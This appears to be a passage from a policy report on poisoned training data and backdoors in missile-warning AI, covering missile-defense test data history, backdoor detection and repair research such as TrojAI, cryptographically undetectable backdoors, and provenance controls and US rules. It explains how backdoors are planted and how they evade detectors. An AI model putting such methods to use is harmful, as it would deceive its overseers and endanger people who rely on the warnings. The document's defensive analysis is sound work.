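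Both groups found that the software depended heavily on prior knowledge. The Phase One team called it fragile and warned that its performance could fall sharply if someone loaded the wrong reference data. The team still predicted that the software would succeed in a later intercept test, partly because Boeing's sensor had already observed the planned targets in IFT-1A, an advantage the United States would not have against an enemy's decoys.

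Reviews of Schwartz's original complaint were mixed. In 1996 Nichols built a version of the Kalman filter from incomplete documents and concluded that the filter was unlikely to improve the software. Nichols tried again in 1998, after talking to TRW's engineers, and found that the filter could work well against simple threats but would probably do worse if the details of the target were uncertain. TRW had already removed the filter in October 1996 because the interceptor's computer wasn't powerful enough, so IFT-1A did not use it.

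#### Was it fraud?

The public evidence doesn't establish fraud. GAO found that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the test's main results and limitations to the program office in writing by April 1998, but it criticized the companies for using words such as "success" and "excellent" without defining them. Program officials said the contractors had told them about all the problems in August 1997, though nobody could produce a record of the conversations.

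The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit, but it relied mainly on the Nichols and Phase One reviews, which had not settled the matter. It also considered a letter from the Army command responsible for the contract. The command did not regard TRW's bills as false claims and pointed out that this kind of research contract required only the contractor's best efforts.

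GAO's own work drew criticism too. Subrata Ghoshroy (2005), the technical advisor on the GAO review, wrote to Representative Howard Berman that the report on Schwartz's allegations was biased toward the contractors. A Pentagon spokesman said that GAO's findings didn't matter because the hardware had been out of the program for more than four years, according to Fox News' *GAO*. That is a fair reply about the hardware, but archived recordings can stay in use long after the sensor that made them is retired.

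A classifier trained on the signals TRW selected would have learned what the objects looked like during the steadiest part of the flight. Testing it on other signals from that part would not have shown how well the classifier handled the early or final seconds. But if TRW had kept every signal, the classifier might have learned to recognize the noise of one defective power supply. Leaving data out can therefore be the right decision, but whoever trains the next model needs to know what is missing.

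A review of the paperwork also could not resolve a scientific disagreement about whether warheads and decoys in space look different in infrared. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed, told GAO that they probably do, contrary to Postol's claim about the objects in IFT-1A, but that engineers might not understand the differences or be able to predict them. If engineers can't, reference data and simulated training examples will both be wrong, even if the people making them are honest.

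### The false alarm of November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's main and backup command centers. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no attack, and recognized within minutes that the alarm was false.

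The missiles in NORAD's 1979 false alarm came from a simulated attack used for testing and exercises. GAO examined the incident in a 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*, along with two false alarms in June 1980 caused by a faulty computer chip. Some accounts of the 1979 error say a technician loaded an exercise tape into the wrong computer, while others describe a software test on a machine connected to the live system. NORAD later set up a separate facility so that staff could test software without using the live system.

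This was an accident. The false data had entered the system after the sensors, so the officers caught the error by comparing their screens with what the satellites and radars had detected.

Labeling this event a false alarm would be accurate, but it would also be the most dangerous way to label it in a training set. An archivist would naturally choose that label because no missiles were in the air. But the exercise's designers had made the tracks look like a Soviet attack, so a model trained on them as a false alarm might classify a real mass attack the same way.

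A single exercise could add enough false tracks to an archive to harm a model trained on it. Sodders gives a rate of about 65 real events a year. If an exercise simulated 1,000 missiles and its tracks were archived as false, it would add about 15 missile-like false tracks for every real event recorded that year. The harm would be smaller if the model could tell the simulated tracks from real ones, because it might then learn to dismiss only the simulated ones.

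Labeling the tracks as missiles, as the exercise script does, would cause the opposite problem. The model would learn the scriptwriters' idea of an attack, and if exercise data leaked into the live system again, the model would probably confirm the false alarm. If the data are still marked as coming from an exercise, developers can avoid both errors by leaving the tracks out or treating them as synthetic data. Nothing public suggests that the 1979 tracks have ever been used in a training set.

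### Easy targets and unproven simulators

Choices made for convenience have probably distorted more missile-defense data than fraud or accidents have. Program officials usually make these choices openly and often for good reasons, so the data can be misleading even when nobody has done anything wrong.

The program, for example, had planned to use several decoys in its early intercept tests. The Welch Panel, an independent group, advised against this because hitting a warhead in space was already so difficult that early tests should not make it harder. After considerable debate, the program manager chose a single decoy, a large balloon. Postol saw this as an attempt to hide the sensor's weakness, but the panel's argument is sound. If an interceptor misses in a test with many decoys, engineers may struggle to tell whether the sensor, the software or the steering was at fault.

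Program officials described IFT-1A as an experiment to reduce the risk in later flights, with no requirement to prove that the sensor was good enough. The decision to use it to assess TRW's software came just before the flight, when some of the tools for analyzing the data didn't exist yet.

The targets in the first four intercept tests also carried a beacon. Young and colleagues (2001), who were critics of the program, examined the beacon's role in a working paper. Its signal replaced radar tracking early in the target's flight because the test range had no suitable radar in the right place. Salon reported that journalists had celebrated the successful test of July 2001 without knowing that the target carried a beacon. Two of the three earlier tests had failed even with the beacon.

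Critics have accepted some of the reasons for such arrangements. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wrote in *An Analysis of the Aegis-LEAP Interceptor for Navy Theater-Wide* that a large target might be appropriate early in a test program but limited what a successful intercept could show. In one Navy test, the interceptor apparently hit the target's booster and would not have destroyed a warhead. Raytheon, a contractor, still announced that the test had demonstrated an ability to defend the country from the sea.

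A model trained on these tests could learn shortcuts. If the only decoy is always a large balloon, the model can get every answer right by treating large objects as decoys, so training would not require it to learn anything subtler about warheads. If it receives radio data in which only the real target carries a beacon, it may learn to identify the target by the beacon. The beacon would then work much like a backdoor's trigger, although nobody planted it, and the model would fail against a warhead that didn't transmit. The Navy's test records would label both a destroyed warhead and a damaged booster as a "hit", so a model trained to predict hits would learn to treat them as the same.

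Such data can also mislead people about how reliable simulators are. According to GAO, the Defense Department expected contractors to demonstrate most of an interceptor's performance in simulation because flight tests are expensive, and used real flights to show that the simulations were reliable. This is efficient if the flights are varied, but flights against one balloon can't validate simulated scenes with many realistic decoys.

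#### The official record since 2000

Official testers have raised concerns about missile-defense testing for more than 25 years. In August 2000, the Pentagon's test office, which independently assesses weapons for the defense secretary and Congress, found that the national missile-defense system had only partly met the criteria for a deployment decision (Pentagon, 2000). Its finding drew on ground and flight tests, and it reported significant delays in development and testing. GAO followed up in 2004 and found that the program was acting on the office's testing recommendations but that the office's assessment needed updating.

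The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys white paper* (2019) argued that intercept tests still used decoys that were easy to tell from the warhead and gave the defense advance information about the targets. It concluded that the tests had not shown whether the system could pick out a warhead in an actual attack. This is a critic's assessment, but it bases its description of the advance information on GAO's account of reference data.

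During the 2010s, the test office's annual reports repeatedly warned that many simulations used in missile-defense ground tests lacked accreditation, or official approval, for assessing how well the system would perform. An unaccredited simulation may still be accurate, but officials often lack the flight data to check.

The office now has fewer people to look for such problems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, arguing that much of its work duplicated testing done elsewhere in the department. GAO still audits missile programs. Its 2026 findings on the low-orbit warning satellites suggest that assessments are still too optimistic, though those findings concerned immature technology, not misleading test data.

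## Can a poisoned model be detected or repaired?

In laboratory tests, researchers can often detect or weaken a backdoor, but no known method does either reliably for every backdoor. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort defenses by whether they act before, during or after training. The Space Force could use all three kinds on a model it trained itself, but only the last kind if a contractor delivers just the finished model. Cinà and colleagues add that most defenses stop only one kind of attack, and that few researchers have tested them against an attacker who knows how they work.

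### Searching the training data

The simplest defense is to delete outliers before training. This assumes that a poisoned example must look different from others with the same label to change what the model learns. An attacker can make poisoned examples less conspicuous, but each one then usually has less effect.

Activation clustering, which two of the radio studies tried, is a way to find poisoned training examples from a model's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. The developers train a model on the suspect data, run every training example through it, and record the activations. Then they split the examples of each class into two groups by how similar their activations are. Poisoned examples often form a small, separate group, because the model classifies them by the trigger instead of by the usual features of the class. The developers can delete that group and train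 again.

This assumes that honest examples don't split into groups too. Launches might, since a short-range rocket and an intercontinental missile behave differently.

One defense, applied during training, limits how far any one example can move the model's parameters. Poisoned examples tend to move them further than other examples do, but so would a real launch that the model has not yet learned to recognize. The limit could therefore also slow the model's learning of rare launches.

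### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try to work out what the trigger is. The best-known method for this, Neural Cleanse, has three main steps:

1. Take a small batch of trusted examples and choose a target class.
2. Search for the smallest change that makes the model assign all of them to that class.
3. Repeat this for every class and compare the sizes of the changes.

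To look for a backdoor in an image classifier, a defender can search for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to a given class. In a clean model, that change usually involves pixels all over the picture. In a backdoored model, the change for the attacker's class is unusually small and may resemble the real trigger. The defender can then retrain the model on correctly labeled examples that contain this change.

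The method works best if the trigger is small and always looks the same. A warning model is also harder to check because it has only two classes, so the defender has only two changes to compare. They would probably need other models trained for the same task to judge whether either change was unusually small.

### What did TrojAI find?

The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its partners built sets of clean and backdoored models and kept some of them hidden. Research teams submitted software that rated how likely each hidden model was to contain a backdoor.

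The teams settled on two approaches, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's parameters and trains a second classifier to separate known clean models from known backdoored ones. It is fast and worked best on small models, but trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful overall.

The table gives results for trigger reconstruction and related methods. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A range covers the results of several teams.

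| What the models did | Round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classified images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classified images | February 2021 | 0.61–0.93 |
| Judged the sentiment of a text | April 2021 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Detected objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Navigated a simple game | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Detected Android malware | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detected malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
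| Generated text | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Many of these scores are impressive, but a real inspection would be harder because the teams usually had sample models of the same kind to practice on. Software tuned for one round often did badly on another, even when both rounds used image classifiers. Clean models with accidental weaknesses also caused persistent false positives.

Backdoors were also common in the test sets. Half of the 288 image classifiers in one set had them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, nine out of ten flagged models have one. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 flagged models does, and inspectors could soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

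Backdoors that work less reliably can be harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe a test of the four best detectors from the text-generation round on 12 models with such backdoors. All four had perfect scores in that round, but their results on these models varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the typical loss was less than 0.05. The mixed result matters because a backdoor meant to cause a false alarm might need to work only occasionally.

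TrojAI covered images, text, simulated agents and cybersecurity, but apparently not radar, radio or infrared sensors. The closest evidence for those sensors comes from the radio and radar experiments, in which researchers tried a few defenses with mixed results.

The Space Force could run its own version of TrojAI by making a few hundred copies of a warning model, planting backdoors in half of them, and training a detector to tell the two halves apart. But if someone had already poisoned the archive, the supposedly clean copies would also contain a backdoor, and the detector would learn to treat it as normal.

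#### DARPA's work on battlefield AI

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, is trying to find out how vulnerable military AI is outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks under conditions they fully controlled. The agency's program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), will form a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) listed data poisoning among the threats and reported that there was no way to assess AI systems the military had already deployed.

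The test systems are a ground vehicle with color cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a drone with color and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much an attacker's access matters. Effects on several sensors and the attacker's access are both relevant to missile warning, although neither test system resembles a warning satellite. No results seem to be public yet.

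### Repairing the model

TrojAI's later rounds asked teams to remove backdoors as well as find them. The organizers scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

The best fidelity described for repairing image classifiers was 0.97, according to a table in the final report, though the report's text gives 0.94. The method behind it compares the model's response to each new input with its responses to 300 trusted images and corrects the response if it looks wrong, without changing the model's parameters. A simple form of pruning, which deletes parts of the network suspected of carrying the backdoor, scored only 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of 51%. A defender who pruned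 a warning model as a precaution could therefore do more harm than the hypothetical attacker. For language models, the best fidelity was also about 0.52.

Retraining on trusted data, the most obvious repair, can leave a backdoor largely intact. In tests reported in *IU* (2026), retraining and pruning with 1% of a large image collection lowered attack success by less than eight percentage points. A more drastic method from TrojAI, Selective Amnesia, first trains the model on trusted examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct labels. This performed well on images and text, but Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved.

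IARPA pursued repair partly because large models are too expensive to throw away. This matters less for a classifier that uses a few dozen features of a track, because retraining it from scratch should be cheap. Most of the expense is in finding data that the developers can trust.

### Training many models and taking a vote

The defenses described so far come with no guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) offers one by limiting the effect of each poisoned example. The developers divide the training data into separate groups, train one model on each group, and let the models vote. They assign each example to a group with a hash function, which turns the example into a number by a fixed rule. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) explains that adding or removing an example can change at most one vote, because each example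 belongs to only one group.

Suppose developers divide 100,000 tracks into 50 groups of about 2,000 and train one model on each. Of the 50 models, 43 classify a new track as a missile and seven classify it as false. Each vote an attacker changes narrows the lead of 36 by two. If the attacker added 17 poisoned tracks, each to a different group, the worst possible result would be 26 to 24, still a majority for "missile". An 18th could produce a tie. The guarantee for this track therefore covers 17 added tracks, whatever they contain, but only eight altered ones, because altering a track can move it to a different group and so affect two models.

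In experiments on handwritten digits, *Deep Partition Aggregation* guaranteed that the model's answers for at least half of the test images would stay the same despite more than 500 added or deleted training images. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also applies to backdoors if the attacker has to poison the training data to make the trigger work.

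But the guarantee holds only for a limited number of poisoned examples. A compromised simulator could put false data in every group and control every vote. Developers could group the data by supplier instead, so that one compromised simulator would affect only one model, but they would need at least three suppliers that shared no code or missile estimates.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

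Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

They gave two main constructions. The first works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a sequence that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. Testers who can run the model but not look inside it have no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the original, because that would amount to forging a signature. A few rounds of retraining won't necessarily remove this backdoor.

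The second construction hides the backdoor even from testers who can see all of the model's parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model that begins by transforming its input with random numbers. The attacker uses the correct data and training procedure, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Telling the two apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

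*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this stronger result covered only single-layer networks and that nobody had tested it on a real design. Others have since extended the idea, including to modern image classifiers in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a version for deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The backdoored and honest models are so statistically similar that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The backdoor lets the trainer alter an input substantially while barely changing the model's output.

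#### Does the theorem apply to poisoned data?

These results apply to an attacker who controls the training, such as a dishonest contractor, not to one who can only alter the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The second construction and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues both leave the training data unchanged, so an audit of the data would find nothing.

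*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of training examples. If training on such examples can teach a model to recognize a trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples of the trigger can learn to recognize it by running the same procedure. In experiments with four language models, attackers planted one secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. Neither did better than chance with a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem. However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and someone inspecting a warning model may have none.

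A dishonest trainer would also have trouble using these backdoors against a warning satellite, because they require precise changes to the model's input. A digital signature in the input would not work if noise altered it. An intruder who could edit the data between the satellite and the model would not have this problem.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for removing backdoors whether or not they can be detected. The method avoids running the model directly on an input that an attacker may have chosen.

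Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f with no constant term, so f(x) = f(x − r) + f(r) for any r. The defender picks r at random, runs the model on x − r and r, and adds the two outputs. If both inputs look like ordinary random inputs, neither is likely to trigger the backdoor. Repeating this with new random values and combining the results makes a wrong answer increasingly unlikely. The actual method takes more care to keep the inputs realistic.

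The defender does not need access to the model's parameters but must know something about the correct answers. The proofs cover tasks in which those answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. For other tasks, the method offers no advantage over learning from scratch. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that missile detection has the right structure, particularly for attacks that have never happened.

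Verifying the training is a more practical defense against a dishonest contractor. The second construction from 2022 would fail if the Space Force supplied the random numbers and could check that the contractor had followed an agreed procedure. Such checks are expensive, and they work only if the Space Force knows which procedure to specify. Working that out may be part of what it hired the contractor to do.

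### What still works with few real launches?

The voting defense is weakest when the important class is rare. If developers divided the estimated 83 real launches in the Space Force's study at random among 50 groups, about nine groups would have no launches to train their models on. If each model needs at least 20 launches, there can be only four models. One poisoned example could not overturn a unanimous vote of four, but two could produce a tie.

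A more sophisticated voting scheme probably wouldn't help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defense can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples needed to learn the answer. Here n is about 24,000, because a model would have to see about that many ordinary tracks to encounter 20 launches, and N is only about four times as large.

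Trigger reconstruction works better, but mostly for triggers that make harmless objects look like missiles. The defender can search for these starting from false tracks, which are plentiful. A search for triggers that hide missiles has to start from trusted launches, which are scarcer. Even the first search may return the features of a real missile instead of a planted trigger, since adding either can make a false track look like a missile. An engineer would have to tell the two apart.

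People may struggle to recognize a backdoor trigger even after software has reconstructed it. In a competition described by Reese and colleagues, 100 people tried to identify triggers that software had reconstructed from an image classifier. With one of the better programs, 82% recognized a smiley face but only 5% recognized elephant skin. A reconstructed trigger for a warning model might be a slight shift in speed and altitude, with no picture to recognize.

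Some repairs need few trusted examples. In a test related to TrojAI's best image repair, software that rejected suspicious inputs was right 81% of the time with one trusted image and 90% of the time with 300, but it had first learned from a large set of models with known backdoors. The repair itself also depended on the quality of the images. Using 300 images from a different source raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 29%, and replacing five of 300 good images with poisoned ones raised it to 26%. A small set of well-documented launches may therefore be more useful than a large archive of uncertain origin.

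Launches used to repair a model can't also test whether the repair worked. Splitting 83 launches evenly between repair and testing would roughly double the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect test score, compared with using all 83 for testing.

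## Which provenance controls have been proposed, and what would they catch?

Most checks for backdoors work better if the developers have some data they trust. Provenance controls are meant to provide such data by recording where each piece came from and who made it. Lineage is the record of every change between that origin and the trained model.

These controls are good at catching someone who alters a file after its maker has signed it, but much worse at catching false data from an authorized person or an approved simulator. American agencies recommend most of them and require some, but no public rule seems to require the full set for a warning model.

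### One dataset, four failures

In an invented example, a laboratory simulates 10,000 launches of a foreign missile, using an intelligence estimate of how bright its plume is. It sends the simulations to a contractor, whose software turns them into tracks. The software sometimes confuses a missile with a glint of sunlight, so an employee labels each track as real or false. A second contractor trains a warning model on the labeled tracks, and the Space Force tests and installs it.

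At least four things could go wrong:

- **A file changed in transit:** an intruder alters some scenes between the laboratory and the contractor.
- **A dishonest labeler:** the employee deliberately labels some real tracks as false.
- **A tampered simulator:** someone changes the simulator so that every plume is too bright.
- **An honest modeling error:** the intelligence estimate is wrong, and every plume is too bright for that reason.

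Deliberate tampering with the simulator and an honest mistake in it could produce exactly the same 10,000 scenes, so the Space Force could not tell which had happened by inspecting the scenes.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one label in the file produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the laboratory computes a hash before sending its data, the contractor can compute it again on arrival, and a mismatch means the file has changed.

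An intruder who can replace the file might also replace a hash stored beside it. To guard against this, the laboratory can sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the digital signature but can't forge one.

Hashes would stop one attack on public image collections that are only lists of web addresses. The National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with American and allied partners, describes how an attacker could buy expired web domains on such a list and replace the pictures. For one collection, this could cost as little as $60. If the curators publish a hash of each picture, users can reject any that have changed. Simulator developers who take background pictures from the web could use the same check.

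A valid signature proves where data came from, but not that the data is accurate. If the laboratory's simulator makes every plume 25% too bright, the laboratory will put valid signatures on 10,000 wrong scenes. The NSA gives a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed records of how someone made and edited a file. A signature also can't prove that the right person used the key. The SolarWinds updates that contained a backdoor carried the company's valid signature.

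An append-only log lets people add entries but not alter or delete old ones. One way to build it is to store each entry's hash in the next entry, so that the hashes no longer match if someone changes an old entry. The NSA recommends that people sign the changes they make, and that every lasting edit to an example, even a crop, be recorded as a new entry. It also advises developers to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop and audit the data if the check fails.

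A log of label changes makes it much easier to catch someone who tampers with existing labels. An auditor could go straight to the tracks whose labels had changed from real to false, instead of checking tens of thousands of randomly chosen tracks to find a few relabeled launches.

But if the dishonest employee is the first person to label a track, the false label is the original entry and nothing looks unusual. The log would help only after investigators suspected the employee. They could then find all the labels that person had entered and ask someone else to redo them.

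### Documentation and bills of materials

Dataset documentation, often in the form of a data card, explains where the data came from, how people labeled them and what they are suitable for. It can help expose honest errors. If the card notes that nobody has measured a missile's plume, the next engineer knows to question the brightness given for it. Similarly, a card for data from the Homing Overlay Experiment should record that the target was heated. Documentation is unlikely to expose sabotage, however, because a saboteur would write a card that made the data look sound.

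A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including code from outside suppliers. A bill of materials for AI would add the datasets and any pretrained models. If someone discovers a bad component, the list shows which simulators and models contain it, but the list can't reveal that a component is bad. It could also show whether a simulator such as ASSET includes machine-learned parts whose own training data need checking.

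### Making the data again

A simulator uses random numbers to vary things like clouds and sensor noise. It generates these numbers from a starting number called the seed, so the same program with the same settings and seed should produce the same scenes. If the laboratory signs the exact version of the simulator and records the settings and seeds, another team can regenerate the dataset and compare its hash with the original's.

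Having a second team regenerate scenes and compare them with the originals can catch changes that a signature would miss, such as edits that a laboratory employee made before signing. The team can check a random sample instead of the whole dataset. If the employee altered 60 of 10,000 scenes, a sample of 500 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered scene.

Regeneration catches a tampered simulator only if the second team has an untampered copy. If someone tampered with the program installed at the laboratory, a team that builds the simulator from the approved source code will get different scenes. But if the approved code or settings are corrupt, both teams will get the same wrong scenes.

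Exact regeneration can also fail when no one has tampered with the scenes. Processors may round numbers differently, and even a tiny difference changes the hash. The teams could instead compare the scenes directly and accept small differences, but a saboteur could then try to keep changes small enough to pass.

### Checking the people and the training run

With two-person approval, nobody can change a label or a simulator setting alone. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends requiring several people to authorize any change to a training dataset, and keeping the data in storage that nobody can overwrite. The second person needs to judge each case independently, because someone who only approves a long list of changes may stop looking closely.

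Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad examples to check that data filters still work. An organization could test its human reviewers the same way, as long as it removed the planted examples before training.

A dishonest contractor could submit a sound dataset for inspection and train the model on something else. A hash of the finished model would prove that the Space Force had installed the model it tested, but not what data the model was trained on. The Space Force could check this by repeating the training with the declared data, settings and seed to see whether it got the same model. Training usually can't be repeated exactly, so Banerjee and Aarne want more research on this.

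Another proposal is to save the model's state and the data used at each training step, so that inspectors can later repeat a random sample of steps. If a contractor had used undeclared data in 10 of 10,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that such detailed records would create major storage problems for the most advanced models. Records for a small classifier would be much easier to store. A classifier with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes, so 10,000 copies would fill about 40 gigabytes, compared with about 4,000 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. For a model of either size, the records could prove only that it had learned from the declared data, even if some of those data were false.

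### A second simulator

To catch false data whose provenance records are flawless, developers need to compare the data with another source. They can use real recordings to check data on ordinary launches, but for attacks that have never happened, the best substitute is a second simulator built by different engineers. If the two simulators give very different plume brightnesses for the same launch, at least one is wrong, because of either sabotage or an honest mistake.

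Small disagreements are harder to interpret because untampered simulators also differ, so comparing simulators is more likely to expose a large error than a subtle one.

The two simulators may also rely on the same intelligence. Defense Department (DOD) Instruction 5000.61, reissued in September 2024, gives the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether simulations represent foreign forces accurately (DOD, 2024). This keeps contractors from inventing their own versions of the enemy, but it could lead both simulators to use the same wrong estimate. Developers could reduce this risk by running the second simulator with a wide range of plausible plume values and checking where the warning model starts to miss launches.

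The table shows what each control would do in the invented example.

| Control | File changed in transit | Dishonest labeler | Tampered simulator | Honest modeling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Catch it | Miss it if the labeler signs the labels | Catch changes made after signing | Miss it |
| Append-only log | Helps trace it | Reveals changed labels, but not labels that were false from the start | Shows which data to discard once someone finds the tampering | Shows which data to correct once someone finds the error |
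| Dataset documentation | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | May expose a doubtful assumption |
| Bill of materials | Misses it | Misses it | Helps if the tampering is in a component already known to be bad | Usually misses it |
| Regeneration from a signed simulator | Catches it | Misses it, because a person assigned the labels | Catches it if the approved version is sound | Misses it |
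| Two-person approval | Misses it | Usually catches it if the two work independently | May catch a change that needs approval | May catch it |
| Proof of training data | Catches a swap made after the data were declared | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Independent second simulator | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Can catch it if the two share no code or estimates | Can catch it if their estimates differ |

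### Which rules are in force?

Current American rules require a lot of documentation but little cryptographic checking. The most relevant is the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024. It applies to missile defense and to AI systems that the Pentagon buys through its normal acquisition process, so it would presumably cover a warning model.

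The manual requires a plan that documents the history of the training data. Test plans must identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and explain how the training and test data are related. Program managers must give government testers access to the training data. The testers must keep an independent test set that the developers never see, although it may contain synthetic data. Survivability tests must include data poisoning.

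Access to the training data would let testers look for many of the failures in the table. But the manual does not require them to check signatures or regenerate synthetic data, and the Pentagon's test director can approve exceptions for programs on the test office's oversight list. Staff cuts in 2025 also left the office with fewer people to enforce the rules.

A DOD instruction requires officials to record which version of a simulator they examined, its intended use, and the sources and dates of its data. The instruction covers simulations that support the department's products and decisions. That should include simulations used to generate training data, though the instruction doesn't mention this use.

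The most detailed rule applies only to Space Training and Readiness Command (STARCOM), the part of the Space Force that runs training, tests and exercises. STARCOM's *Model Management* (2026), dated May 28, requires a hash of each AI model's file or parameters, a record of the data or simulators behind it, a model card and a software bill of materials. A major update cancels the model's accreditation. A model that goes about two years without an update or evaluation also needs a review, and the reviewer should be someone who did not develop it.

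Before accreditation, each model must pass a "golden scenario", a test with a known or expected outcome, often based on a historical event. STARCOM's example is a past close approach between spacecraft. For a mass missile attack, the expected outcome would have to come from assumptions.

When Space Training and Readiness Command gives a model to an outside organization, including an ally, it must also supply the accreditation report, model card and bill of materials. The rule would not normally apply to False Track Reduction or FORGE, because Space Systems Command buys both, but that command could use it as a list of records to demand.

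### Voluntary guidance and unfinished rules

The 2025 guidance recommends hashes, signatures and append-only logs more explicitly than the Pentagon's test manual does, but the guidance is voluntary. Agencies including CISA, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense companies and owners of national security systems to review it.

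Some of NSA's advice is less suited to warning models. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this may do little against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the clean data, as Souly and colleagues found with language models. NSA also says that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to be an attack than a gradual one, but a dormant backdoor would cause no change until its trigger appeared.

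NSA also recommends that buyers ask data suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. This would make suppliers more careful, but a supplier unaware of an intrusion could sign the certificate in good faith.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defense authorization act, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and make contractors follow it. The framework must address data poisoning and insider threats, and the law includes the data used to develop a system in what must be protected. But the Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of new security requirements against how much they would slow AI development.

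The act became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but none for completing the framework. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress set the same deadline for a department-wide AI security policy and asked for a report on existing practices by August 31. About three weeks before that date, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due. There seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon has delivered the report or completed the framework.

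Other parts of the act could lead to provenance rules. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, the act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

At the same time, the Pentagon is trying to reduce the burden on contractors. In July 2026 it suspended the next phase of its CMMC security program, although Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* notes that contractors' existing security duties still apply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the Pentagon's current AI strategy emphasizes speed. The report also recommends that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

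A Senate bill would go further by making companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million disclose sabotage of their data or models, according to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have to report a national security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and confirm at least every 90 days that their earlier disclosures were still accurate. The bill would help only if the company noticed the sabotage, and a supplier of simulated scenes could fall below the $100 million threshold.

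### What a recent solicitation asks for

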